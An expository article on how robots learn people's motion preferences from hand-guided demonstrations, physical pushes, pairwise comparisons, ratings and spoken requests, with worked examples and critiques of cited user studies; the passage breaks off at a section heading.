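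In kinesthetic teaching, a person guides the robot's arm by hand while the motors cancel the arm's weight, so moving it takes little effort. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) compares this method with teaching by joystick and by hand gestures. It reports that people found hand-guiding intuitive and found that they could use it to express every motion of the robot. Hesitant demonstrations were less likely to replay successfully.

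A robot can learn a person's preferences by comparing the trajectory they demonstrate with the one it had planned. If the person kept farther from an obstacle than the robot had planned to, they probably care more about distance than the current reward function implies, so the learning program adjusts the function's weights to match. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Simply replaying the demonstration is of little use once the goal or an obstacle has moved, because a recording doesn't include the reason for a detour.

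### Four features and one update rule

Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues (2023), in *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning*, built such a system for a seven-jointed arm that carries things past an obstacle. They chose four kinds of feature that earlier research had treated as matters of preference. Three of them describe a point on the path:

| What the feature measures | Formula | Value |
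| --- | --- | --- |
| Height h above the table | 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(h − p))) | Rises from 0 to 1, halfway at a medium height p |
| Distance d from the obstacle's centre | exp(−βd²) | 1 at the centre, falling towards 0 farther away |
| Sideways distance S from the obstacle's centre | 2 / (1 + exp(γS)) − 1 | 0 above the obstacle, near 1 far to one side, near −1 far to the other |

The constants λ, β and γ set how sharply each curve bends. (The article's height formula has h + p, which would put the middle of the curve at −p.) The height curve flattens at both ends, so a demonstration at 75 cm gives the robot almost the same information as one at 70 cm.

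For speed, the program cuts the trajectory into segments and compares each segment's average speed with nine preset speeds. Each preset speed has its own feature, which is highest when the segment's average speed matches it. The program uses one set of these features for segments near the obstacle and another for the rest, so a person can teach one speed for passing the obstacle and a different speed elsewhere.

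The program adds up each feature over the whole trajectory. As in the bench example, the reward is a weighted sum, where Φ denotes these totals and θ the weights.

The planner also has objectives of its own, with weights that the researchers set by hand. These favour short paths, a low default speed and staying clear of the obstacle. Only the weights for the person's preferences change with teaching. After each demonstration, the program applies one rule:

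θ ← θ + α(Φ(human) − Φ(robot))

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. A feature gains weight if its total is higher on the person's trajectory than on the robot's, loses weight if it is lower, and keeps the same weight if the totals are equal.

### One update, worked through

For example, suppose a trajectory has a single sample and distance is the only feature. The robot planned to pass 0.2 m from the obstacle's centre, but the person guides it past at 0.5 m. With β = 10, the feature is exp(−0.4) = 0.67 for the robot's planned path and exp(−2.5) = 0.08 for the corrected one. With α = 0.5, the weight changes by 0.5 × (0.08 − 0.67), a fall of about 0.29.

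If the weight started at zero, closeness now costs points. How far the robot moves away depends on what it gives up by doing so. Suppose it can choose distances in steps of 10 cm, and each step away from the obstacle costs 0.05 points in extra path length. Moving from 20 to 30 cm gains 0.078 points and moving from 30 to 40 cm gains 0.060, so both are worthwhile. The next step gains only 0.035, so the robot stops at 40 cm, short of what the person showed. If the person repeats the same demonstration, this happens:

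| Demonstration | Robot's distance before | Weight afterwards | Robot's next distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 cm | −0.29 | 40 cm |
| 2 | 40 cm | −0.35 | 40 cm |
| 3 | 40 cm | −0.41 | 40 cm |
| 4 | 40 cm | −0.47 | 50 cm |

A fifth demonstration would not change the weights, because the two trajectories now match. A real trajectory has many samples, so its totals differ by much more and the weights change faster. They can change too fast, and the researchers had to tune the learning rate by hand.

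A negative weight on this feature must push the arm away from the obstacle, because Avaei and colleagues' planner maximises the reward. They write, however, that it attracts the arm.

### Path first, then speed

The planner first draws a smooth curve from the start to the goal through one movable point, and shifts that point until the path scores as high as possible. It then keeps the path fixed and adjusts only the timing.

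Planning path and speed together had odd side effects. Rewarding high speed led to longer paths. Rewarding a certain region made the arm slow down there, because a slower arm leaves more samples in the region and each sample adds to the score. Planning path and speed in separate stages removes both problems and lets people demonstrate each one on its own. But the planner cannot account for joint speed and acceleration, and planning can take minutes.

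### What 14 people taught the robot

Avaei and colleagues let 14 people choose which preferences to teach a robot arm, whereas researchers in most earlier experiments of this kind told participants which preference to teach. Six of the 14 had used robot arms before. Each participant guided the arm along a path they liked, then demonstrated speed separately, with the arm restricted to a straight line. The robot then planned motions for two new scenes, with the start, goal or obstacle in a different place. Participants could correct the path with further demonstrations until they were satisfied.

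Participants had to do little further teaching in the new scenes. Most accepted the robot's first attempt, and on average they handled the arm for only 16.5 seconds before they were satisfied. One participant with strict ideas about height needed three rounds in the first scene. Participants rated the mental and physical workload as low.

Most people chose a constant, medium speed. At least one taught the robot to slow down near the obstacle, and at least one taught it to go faster there.

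People's choice was limited because the researchers had explained before the experiment which preferences the robot could capture. Someone who cared about the tilt of the gripper, for example, had no reason to try teaching it. People also had no competing method to compare this one with. Planning the speed in full took up to three minutes, so the robot instead picked the preset speed that best matched the demonstration, and it never revised that choice. People's satisfaction with the speed is therefore evidence about this shortcut rather than the full method.

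In a second experiment, everyone taught the same three preferences: pass on the side nearer the robot, stay far from the obstacle and keep high above the table. The researchers measured how far the robot's path strayed from the person's own demonstrations and divided the result by the distance from start to goal. By this measure the robot did worse in the two shorter scenes. Multiplying the distance back in removes the difference:

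| Scene | Start to goal | Relative error | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.08 m | 0.14 | 15 cm |
| 2 | 0.74 m | 0.20 | 15 cm |
| 3 | 0.88 m | 0.17 | 15 cm |

People also saw two decoy paths per scene, each ignoring one of the three preferences. The decoys were 19 to 29 cm off, and people clearly rated the learned path higher. So the method captures roughly what someone wants, with an average error of 15 cm. That may be fine for passing an obstacle, but it is a large error close to a person, since 15 cm changes the permitted speed by more than 0.2 m/s in the startle formula of Kirschner and colleagues.

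### From a bag of tomatoes to a person

The obstacle in these experiments was a bag of tomatoes, so it is an assumption that the same features and weights would describe how people want an arm to move past them.

The most obvious problem is speed. It is reasonable to want the arm to hurry past a bag, but if the program treated a worker as just another obstacle, the same lesson would make the arm speed up beside the worker's hands, where the startle limit requires it to slow down. The geometry also differs, because a bag has one centre and stays where it is, while a worker has a head and two hands that move separately and matter to different degrees.

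People may also demonstrate a shorter distance than they want when the arm moves by itself. A person guiding the arm knows where it will go next and can stop it at any time, and Gervasi and colleagues found that people were more comfortable when they controlled a robot's timing. Nobody seems to have tested this effect on demonstrated distance, though it would be easy to have people teach an arm to pass their own forearm and then rate the result while busy with a task.

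The method also does not guarantee that the arm will avoid a collision. The planner had firm limits on the arm's speed and the space it could use, but collision avoidance was only a term in the score, which a strong preference can outweigh. Suppose someone has taught the robot to stay close to the bag, giving the distance feature a weight of +5. With β = 10, moving one sample from 15 cm to 5 cm from the centre of the bag adds 0.88 points to the score. If the penalty for touching the bag is 0.5 points for that sample, the highest-scoring path goes through the bag. Avaei and colleagues report that a strong preference for closeness could produce a brief collision. Raising the penalty helped only partly, because a large enough penalty began to distort the preferences. If a person were in place of the bag, a separate safety check would have to reject such a path whatever its score.

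### Pushing the arm while it moves

Giving a full demonstration interrupts the work, so a worker who sees the arm coming too close would rather push it away. Most robots that allow contact treat a push as a disturbance. The arm yields like a spring and returns to its planned path as soon as the person lets go, so the worker has to push it again on the next pass.

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, treat the push as information instead. Their program spreads the effect of the push along the planned trajectory, bending it smoothly, and assumes the person intended the bent version. It then applies the same update rule as Avaei and colleagues, with the bent trajectory in place of the demonstration, and plans again while the arm is still moving. If someone pushes the arm away from one obstacle, the arm also keeps farther from the next one.

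In the first of two studies, ten people corrected an arm that carried a cup at the wrong angle, too high above the table or over a laptop. They used less force and spent less time in contact with the arm when it learned from their corrections than when it only yielded. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.10 when it learned, against 1.70 when it only yielded. However, they did not find the learning robot more predictable, and one participant said that after a hard push it sometimes "seem[ed] to fall into another mode". This may matter at a bench, since several of the experiments with robot arms suggest that people dislike motion they can't predict. The researchers had also prescribed the preferences by showing people the trajectory to aim for.

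A push usually changes more than one feature. A worker who shoves the gripper away from their sleeve may also lift it and tilt the part it is carrying. If the push changes the distance feature by −0.30, height by +0.10 and tilt by +0.05, and α = 0.5, the ordinary rule changes the three weights by −0.15, +0.05 and +0.025, so the robot also learns to carry parts higher and at an angle. Losey and colleagues therefore tried a second version, which updates only the weight of the feature that changed most.

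A study with 12 people compared the two versions. When both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong, the version that updated one feature at a time learned more accurate weights. When only the height was wrong, that version was better at leaving the angle alone but learned the height less accurately. Perhaps some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, in which case the program would have learned nothing about height from them. People felt they had to undo fewer mistakes with the one-at-a-time version, but the time and force they spent on corrections did not differ significantly between the two.

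Both versions treat each push separately. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) extends the approach to related pushes, such as one that moves the arm aside followed by one that lowers it.

Pushes are poorly suited to teaching speed. Avaei and colleagues gave the same demonstration, in which the arm slowed down close to an obstacle, to their own program and a version of the push-based one. They then tested both in nine new scenes, made by moving the start, goal or obstacle. Only their own program slowed the arm near the obstacle, because the push-based one cannot represent speed preferences. They ran this comparison in simulation and tuned both programs by hand.

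The method also assumes that people push the arm on purpose, which may not hold near a worker who is concentrating on something else. If the worker startles and knocks the arm aside, the program would learn from that push as if the worker had meant to correct the arm's height and distance.

### Choosing a slightly better motion

Hand-guiding a many-jointed arm can be difficult, and people don't always know what the best motion would look like. Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, ask users only to improve on the robot's proposed trajectory. Their program lists trajectories on a screen, ordered by predicted score, and the user clicks on the first one that is better than the top one. The user can also move the arm by hand to change a single point on the path. The program then shifts its weights towards the features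 of the improved trajectory, again by the difference between those features and the original trajectory's.

This works even if the improvements are small. Suppose that each round of feedback closes, on average, at least a fraction a of the gap between the robot's trajectory and the best one. After T rounds, the average shortfall in score is then at most proportional to

1 / (a√T)

plus a term for the user's mistakes. Halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. A user who closes a tenth of the gap each time may need up to a hundred times as many rounds as one who always shows the best trajectory, but the robot still gets there.

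In practice it took far fewer. Five users trained a two-armed robot on ten supermarket checkout tasks. Each task took an average of about three choices from the list, two corrections by hand and 5.5 minutes. This time is not comparable with the 16.5 seconds reported by Avaei and colleagues, which covers only the handling of the arm. Users relied more on choosing from the list for easy tasks and on moving the arm for hard ones.

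The results provide little evidence about how much preferences differ between people. On average, users scored the trajectories they had trained 3.8 out of 5 and those trained by others 3.6. Two of the five users preferred the others' trajectories to their own.

### When the object changes what matters

In the handover experiment by Oechsner and colleagues, people wanted more distance from a chef's knife than from a sponge. A reward function with a plain distance feature cannot reproduce this, because it scores a path the same whatever the gripper holds.

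Jain and colleagues dealt with the problem by labelling every object with properties such as sharp, fragile, hot or liquid. The program learns separate weights for each pairing of a property of the carried object with a property of a nearby object. This helped when the robot carried something sharp near a person. On a measure of how well each method ranked trajectories, where 1 is perfect, the learned function scored 0.90, compared with 0.33 for a planner with hand-written rules and 0.31 for one that only avoided obstacles. However, the study compared the rankings with an expert's ratings, not with ratings from the people near the sharp object. The number of weights also grows quickly as properties are added. Six properties give 36 pairings with four features each, or 144 weights.

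In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) start from the idea that a person's priorities often stay the same while the situation changes how much a feature counts. Someone can care equally about safety with a sponge and with a knife, but closeness threatens safety only with the knife. So their program keeps the weights that represent priorities the same across situations and learns how to reshape the feature.

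In the obstacle example, the weight after the fourth demonstration was −0.47, and the robot kept 50 cm away. If we multiply the distance feature by the sharpness of the object, say 1 for a knife and 0.2 for a sponge, nobody has to teach the two objects separately. With the knife, the robot still stays 50 cm away. With the sponge, the first step outwards gains only 0.025 points and loses 0.05, so the robot stays at 20 cm.

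Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' program learns the reshaping from comparisons instead of assuming a simple multiplication. It shows a person two situations, and the person picks the one where the robot better respects a named feature, such as distance from people. In simulations, the program needed about a tenth as many questions about preferences as methods that learn everything together.

Twelve people then taught the program how the sharpness of a utensil should affect its distance from a person. After only 25 answers, they rated the reshaped feature as closer to their preferences than the plain one, and the ratings levelled off between 50 and 100 answers. Six of the 12 wanted roughly the same pattern, and the other six described five different variations. A robot could start with the common pattern, but it would have needed to change it for half of these people. All 12 judged the results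 on a screen, so it isn't known whether they would have felt more at ease beside an arm that followed the preferences they had taught.

### When the feature is missing

All of these update rules can only change the weights of features the program already has. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes what happens when a person corrects something that none of those features measure. A woman pushes a robot arm away because it is too close to her. The program has a feature for height above the table but none for distance from people. Her push also lowers the arm a little, so the program treats the push as a preference for keeping the arm closer to the table. The arm then moves lower but stays just as close to her.

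More pushes would make this worse. Tracking uncertainty about the weights doesn't help either, because the program would only be comparing wrong explanations.

Bobu and colleagues' remedy is to check whether the push makes sense as a way of changing the features the program knows. If the woman had wanted the arm lower, she would have pushed it down. The program calculates the smallest push u* that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push u:

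b = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of joints and b measures how efficient the push was. Suppose the arm has seven joints and the actual push has a squared size of 25, in arbitrary units. If the smallest sufficient push has a squared size of 20, b is 0.70, and the person probably meant to change the height. If the smallest sufficient push has a squared size of only 1, b is 0.15, and most of the effort must have been for something else. The program uses b to estimate the probability that the push was about a known feature, and learns less when that probability is low.

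In a study with 12 people, this significantly reduced errors when the program lacked the feature they were correcting, and made no detectable difference when it had the feature. But it only stops the robot from learning the wrong thing, so the woman still has to push the arm away every time it passes.

The check can also fail. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) notes that the known features sometimes explain a person's input fairly well even though the important one is missing. The program then treats the remaining mismatch as slight clumsiness by the person.

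To solve the woman's problem, the robot needs the missing feature. One way to teach that feature is with a feature trace. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes this method as the basis of its own work. The person moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong to a place where it is weak, for example from right beside their body to well away from it. From a few such traces, a neural network learns a function that decreases along each of them, and the planner can use that function as a new feature. To teach distance from people this way, the person must first put the arm where they least want it. Ngui and colleagues avoid the risk of damage by using a virtual robot in a headset.

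Traces can also be ambiguous. When a cup stood next to a laptop and the arm moved away from both, none of the programs that Ngui and colleagues tested could tell which object mattered. They then kept the robot's motion fixed and moved the laptop instead, so that only the laptop could explain the change, and one of the programs learned roughly the right feature. The researchers produced all the traces themselves, so it is unknown whether other people would find this natural. At a bench, a worker might similarly slide their chair back until a repeated motion feels acceptable.

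A robot can also learn without preset features. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) train a neural network to score whole trajectories. The network learns to score the motion a person showed higher than slightly altered versions of it. They report that this method learns new or unexpected tasks more accurately than methods with preset features. However, a programmer can no longer look at a single weight to see how much distance from the worker affects the score.

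Demonstrations may not reveal a person's preference about a feature, even when the robot's program includes that feature. Someone who concentrates on keeping a cup upright may pass a laptop at 20 cm one time and 50 cm the next. The demonstrations look the same whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or had no attention to spare for it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot checks whether a feature varies more between demonstrations than it would if the person were controlling it. If so, the robot reports that it is uncertain about that feature and asks for demonstrations that take it into account. In a study with a real robot arm, people's new demonstrations were more informative after such a request than when they had no guidance or only watched the robot move.

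This requires several demonstrations, because a single one has no variation to measure. Participants in Avaei and colleagues' first experiment usually demonstrated the path only once. If someone happened to pass close to the bag because they were thinking about height, the robot would have learned that they like passing close to it.

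## Learning preferences from comparisons and ratings

Guiding a robot by hand shows it where to move better than how fast to move. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, point out that people find it difficult to demonstrate some motions, such as those of an arm with many joints, and just as difficult to give a motion a numerical score. But most people can watch two motions and say which one they prefer.

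Demonstrations can misrepresent what people want, even when they are easy to give. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) found that people wanted an autonomous car to drive more defensively than they did themselves. They chose the style they believed was their own, but they actually drove more aggressively. If the same is true of robot arms, people who guide an arm by hand may show it a faster and closer motion than they want.

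### From a choice to a belief

People sometimes choose the motion they like less, especially when the two are nearly alike. Learning programs therefore usually treat a choice as partly random:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

R(A) and R(B) are the person's reward scores for the two motions. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. If they differ by one point, the person chooses the higher-scoring motion with probability 0.73, and if they differ by three points, 0.95. In the earlier bench example, one worker's weights gave the detour −7 and the direct path −8, so this worker would choose the detour 73% of the time. If all the weights were five times as large, the worker would choose it 99% of the time. The proportions between the weights therefore describe what a person cares about, and their overall size describes how consistently the person chooses.

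The weights are unknown, so the program assigns a probability to each of many possible sets of weights. After each answer, it multiplies each set's probability by the likelihood of that answer under those weights, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose there are only two hypotheses, "dislikes speed" and "dislikes closeness", and the program starts with even odds. The worker sees a slow motion that passes nearby and a fast one that keeps farther away, and chooses the slow one. Someone who dislikes speed would do so with a probability of 0.8, and someone who dislikes closeness with a probability of 0.3. The probability of "dislikes speed" becomes

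0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73

If the worker gives the same answer again, the probability rises to 0.88. If the worker chooses the fast motion the second time, it falls to 0.43. The likelihoods of that second answer are 0.2 and 0.7, so one careless choice can cancel the evidence from an accurate answer.

### When every fast motion is also a near one

Now suppose the program only compares fast motions that pass nearby with slow ones that keep their distance, and the worker usually chooses the slow, distant motion. If this choice has a probability of 0.8 under both hypotheses, each answer multiplies the probabilities of both hypotheses by the same number, so the odds are still even after a thousand answers.

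In the choice model, if one motion is one unit faster and one unit closer than the other, the difference in their scores depends only on the sum of the two weights. A weight of −1.4 on speed alone, −1.4 on closeness alone or −0.7 on each would all produce the same answers. A program that put all the weight on speed would slow the arm but let it come just as near, which would not help a worker who minds closeness.

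Experiments on comfort can have the same problem. In the stylus experiment by Héraïz-Bekkis and colleagues, the regular pattern was both the closest and the fastest on average, so if it had disturbed people most, the researchers could not have told whether closeness or speed was responsible.

Collecting more answers of the same kind doesn't help, as Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed with three simulated robot tasks. For each task, they trained a reward function on 52,326 comparisons, with the answers generated from a known reward. The learned functions correctly predicted 93% to 98% of new answers. But robots trained to maximise them often failed:

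| Task | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching a target | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person with a spoon | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch on a person's arm | 1% | 97% |

In most of the feeding examples, the spoon approached from in front of the face. The program learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so a spoon behind the person's head scored better than one that fed them. The accuracy test could not reveal this because its comparisons also contained few motions behind the head.

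At the bench, the solution is to have the worker compare a slow motion that passes nearby with a fast one that keeps its distance. With the weights above, someone who minds only speed chooses the slow motion 80% of the time, someone who minds only closeness 20%, and someone who minds both equally 50%. If the worker chooses the slow motion three times in a row, the odds that they mind only speed rather than only closeness rise from 1:1 to 64:1.

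### Letting the program choose the pairs

A programmer may not notice that two features always change together, especially among a dozen features. In active querying, the program itself looks for the most useful pair to compare. The choice of question matters because each comparison provides at most one bit of information, according to *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for such methods.

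Sadigh and colleagues choose the pair whose answer should rule out the most candidate weights, a method called volume removal. In a simulated driving task, their program learned faster than programs that did not choose their questions this way.

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found a flaw in this method. A question comparing two identical motions gets the highest possible score, because the program can't predict which one the person will choose. Nearly identical motions can also score well. If a robot knows only that someone's preferred speed is between 0 and 10 m/s, it may ask them to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s. A reliable answer would halve the range, but people can't give one because the two speeds look the same to them.

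Bıyık and colleagues instead maximise the information gain:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | weights)

H measures uncertainty in bits, from 0 for a certain answer to 1 for a coin toss. The first term is the program's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is how unsure the person would be, averaged over the possible weights. A good question has an answer that the program can't predict but the person can give easily. The following table applies both methods to the two hypotheses at even odds. The volume-removal score is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the two answers.

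| Motions compared | Chance of choosing the first if the person dislikes speed | Same, if the person dislikes closeness | Volume-removal score | Information gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two identical motions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Slow and far, fast and near | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0 bits |
| Slow and near, fast and far | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.28 bits |
| Slow and near, fast and far, with larger differences | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.71 bits |

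Both methods avoid the confounded pair, but only information gain also avoids the identical motions and favours the larger differences.

Bıyık and colleagues tested the methods on 15 people in two simulations and on 12 people with a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions, 15 from each method. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the simulations, they also preferred the motion learned from those questions, but the researchers didn't test this with the real arm. Participants ranked the features by importance before starting, to encourage consistent answers. People without this preparation may answer less reliably.

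The same researchers suggest two ways to spare people pointless questions. One is to offer "about equal" as an answer, which reduced the number of wrong answers in simulations. The other is to weigh each question's value against its burden, such as the time it takes, and stop when no remaining question is worth asking. Searching for a good question also takes time, so *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) proposes generating several at once, which shortens the wait but may require more questions in total.

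### Asking about the motion instead of the weights

Some answers can improve the program's estimate of the weights without changing what the robot does. In the bench example, the detour is better for any closeness weight below −0.067, so the robot should take it whether the true weight is −0.1 or −0.2.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, therefore ask about the pairs where a wrong guess would matter most. For two possible sets of weights, their program finds the best path under each and calculates how much more it would cost under the other set than that set's own best path. Taking the direct path for the worker who prefers the detour would cost 8 instead of 7, or 14% more, and taking the detour for the worker who prefers the direct path would cost 6.5 instead of 6, or 8% more. The program adds these two increases, takes into account how likely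 each set of weights is, and asks about the pair with the highest result.

In simulations, the method needed few questions. For a mobile robot with 19 weights to learn, it found the simulated user's best path within five questions in nearly all trials. This is less surprising given that the robot had at most 32 candidate paths for each journey, since five yes-or-no answers can in principle distinguish 32 paths. In a driving task with many features, the method came very close after eight questions in most trials. In a simpler driving task, it did about as well as information gain.

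Wilde and colleagues also tested whether the learned preferences worked in new scenes. In the two driving tasks, they changed the other car's starting position. Weights that produced good paths in the original scene usually did so in the new ones too, with correlations of 0.92 in the simpler task and 0.80 in the other. Closeness to the true weights predicted performance in the new scenes much less well, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.27. For the mobile robot, success on one journey did not predict success on another. Its features recorded whether it crossed particular marked areas, so one journey revealed little about areas that mattered only on another. Preferences about speed or distance from people should therefore transfer better than preferences about particular places.

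However, the simulated users had fixed weights, while real people's preferences depend on the situation, as Basu and colleagues found with driving styles. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) gives another example: someone may prefer a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but dislike a fast, silent robot because it could startle them. A reward function that scores speed and silence separately would give that robot the highest score. To learn that someone dislikes the combination, the program needs a feature for it and has to show people a robot that is both fast and silent.

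### How many questions real people answered

In *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2020), 31 people drew traffic rules for a mobile robot, including speed limits and areas to avoid, on a map of a simulated factory. They then compared up to 20 pairs of routes, seeing how long each route took and which rules it broke. All but one accepted at least one alternative to the route that followed their rules. With the original rules, the robot's tasks took 1.81 times as long as they would have without rules. After the comparisons, they took 1.55 times as long.

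This shows that people often don't realise how much time their rules add. But they judged the routes on a map and never had to walk near the robot, so we can't conclude that they would be comfortable with the result. A reduction in time was also likely because the program initially treated every rule as strict, and the comparisons could only relax them.

The same article summarises the user study by Sadigh and colleagues, in which ten people each answered ten questions and saw an improvement. The researchers had used 200 questions in simulation to show that the method converges.

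Those programs learned a few weights for preset features. A neural network that learns its own features generally needs many more answers. For *PAWS* (2026), ten people made 500 comparisons for each of two simulated tasks, pressing a button and opening a door. *SPLC* (2026), on robots that move through crowds, generates the answers automatically from set criteria because people struggle to give enough accurate ones. But the robot then learns the criteria its designers chose, which may not be what people in the crowd want.

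Questions take longer to answer with a real robot than on a screen, but people seem to tolerate a few dozen. After about 40 handovers each, participants in *Optometrist's Algorithm for Personalizing Robot-Human Handovers* rated their workload at only 2.68 out of 7. They chose handovers that were faster and closer than the middle of the available range, though most did not let the robot come very close. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* argues that even well-chosen comparisons demand too much effort from people with paralysis.

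Learned preferences can differ greatly between people. In *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Painting Combining Preference-Based Optimization and Dynamic Motion Primitives* (2026), the preferred duration of a shared painting task ranged from about 14 to 50 seconds, so no single default speed would have suited everyone.

### Ratings and bodily signals

A rating on a seven-point scale could convey more than a choice between two motions, but ratings are harder to interpret. People disagree about what "slow" means, and one person's 4 may be another's 5. *APReL* adds that ratings take more mental effort than comparisons. Ratings also shift as people get used to a robot.

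*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) combines comparisons and ratings. People see two motions and move a slider to show how strongly they prefer one. The program can infer from a slight preference that the motions' scores are close, which it can't infer from a plain choice. In a driving simulation, the program learned better from the slider than from choices.

Robots could use bodily signals instead of asking workers questions. *Exploring psychophysiological methods for human-robot collaboration in construction* describes robots that speed up when a worker's measured mental load is low and slow down when it is high. In *Maximising Coefficiency of Human-Robot Handovers through Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a robot used measures of physical and mental strain to learn how to hand over a mug, including the distance, the speed and the way the mug faced. The researchers compared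 the learned settings with what the 12 participants said they preferred, which is important because the least tiring handover is not necessarily the one a person wants.

Such adaptation does not always reassure people. In Tusseyeva and colleagues' study, participants felt slightly less safe with an arm that slowed down when their heart rate rose. A raised heart rate also doesn't show whether the person minded the arm's speed, its closeness or something unrelated to the robot, so confounding is an even worse problem than with comparisons. A sudden change in the signal might work better as a cue to ask the worker a question.

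### Mobile robots trained on people's feedback

Researchers at the University of Bonn have trained mobile robots on preferences that people expressed in virtual reality. In *Learning Personalized Human-Aware Robot Navigation Using Virtual Reality Demonstrations* (2022), 24 people demonstrated how a robot should drive around them. They rated the resulting personalised navigation as more comfortable than two standard navigation programs, and less likely to bring the robot unpleasantly close. They also found a real robot with the same training comfortable. *Learning Depth Vision-Based Personalized Robot Navigation From Dynamic Demonstrations in Virtual Reality* (2022) extends the method to scenes in which both the person and the robot move.

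de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, then used comparisons to test whether it matters how people see the robot. Each of 31 people judged the same 25 pairs of motions in virtual reality, on video from above and on video from the person's viewpoint, for a total of 2,325 answers. People were more confident in their judgements in virtual reality. But for any two of the three views, they chose the same motion only 67% to 69% of the time, when random answers would have agreed 50% of the time.

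The researchers conclude that preferences change with the interface, but inconsistent answers could explain much of the disagreement. If people had a fixed preference for each pair but expressed it only 81% of the time, two rounds of answers would agree on 69% of pairs. Nobody judged the same pair twice in the same view, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. When people's choices differed, they tended to favour shorter, straighter paths on video and more room around the person in virtual reality.

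The robots that de Heuvel and colleagues trained on these answers showed a similar pattern in 1,000 simulated runs:

| Training | Average closest distance to the person | Runs ending in a collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choices in virtual reality | 1.33 m | 5.8% |
| Choices on video from above | 1.20 m | 5.8% |
| Choices on video from the person's viewpoint | 1.28 m | 4.9% |
| No human choices | 1.25 m | 5.2% |

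The robot trained on video from above came closer to people than the one trained without any human choices. The differences in collision rates are small enough to be due to chance, so there is no evidence that the training made the robots safer. This is not surprising, because the researchers had removed all motions with collisions before people made their choices, so nobody could reject one. The training also combined all participants' answers for each view, so it did not adapt a robot to any one person.

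### When both options are bad

A choice between two motions doesn't show whether either is acceptable. In the choice model, raising or lowering both scores by 100 points leaves the probability unchanged. Suppose a worker compares two motions in which the gripper moves at 0.4 and 0.5 m/s, 10 cm from their hand. If they choose the slower one, the program can infer that they prefer less speed, but not that both speeds are more than twice the startle limit of 0.18 m/s. Like the comfort predictor for pedestrians, the learned reward can rank motions but can't certify any of them as acceptable.

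One remedy is to allow another kind of answer. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) also lets people label a trial a "crash" if it was totally undesirable. In tests on artificial problems, this substantially reduced the number of crashes without slowing down the learning. *HALO* (2025) trains a mobile robot partly on yes-or-no answers about views from its own camera, including whether the robot is in immediate danger. A pedestrian might judge the same moment differently, because these answers are based on the robot's view.

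These answers still depend on what a person can see. A video doesn't show how far an arm would travel after an emergency stop or how hard it would hit. People also can't judge the robot's limits by eye. In the painting experiment, one motion the program proposed was impossible because it required the robot's joints to move too fast.

People may also choose differently when watching a robot on video than when standing beside it. In Song and colleagues' study, people who watched videos rated fast delivery robots as more comfortable than people in the corridor did, so a program trained on video ratings could choose too high a speed. Video is still useful for the early questions, which cover a wide range of motions, including some that would be unsafe to try near a person. The worker could then answer the last few questions beside the real arm while doing the job, choosing only between motions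 that have passed a safety check.

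## Turning spoken or written preferences into robot motion

A worker who wants a robot arm to move differently could answer thirty comparison questions, but would probably rather say "slower, and not so close to my face". The robot's software then has to work out how much slower to move, whether to slow down everywhere or only near the face, and how many centimetres count as close.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, built a system that lets people change a robot's motion by speaking while it scratches, feeds or washes them. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, turns each remark into multipliers. "Go slower" halves the speed, a change the researchers judged large enough to notice. If someone asks for slower motion only near one part of the body, the system multiplies the speed by

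1 − 0.5 exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the distance from that part and σ is 7 cm. The robot then moves at 50% of its planned speed at the body part itself, 70% at a distance of 7 cm and 99% at 20 cm. A worker who disliked an arm passing 20 cm from their face would notice no change. The researchers chose 7 cm in pilot tests for tasks such as washing a forearm, and a bench would need a larger value. So even when the language model understands the request correctly, the result depends on numbers that the person never mentioned.

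### From a sentence to a plan

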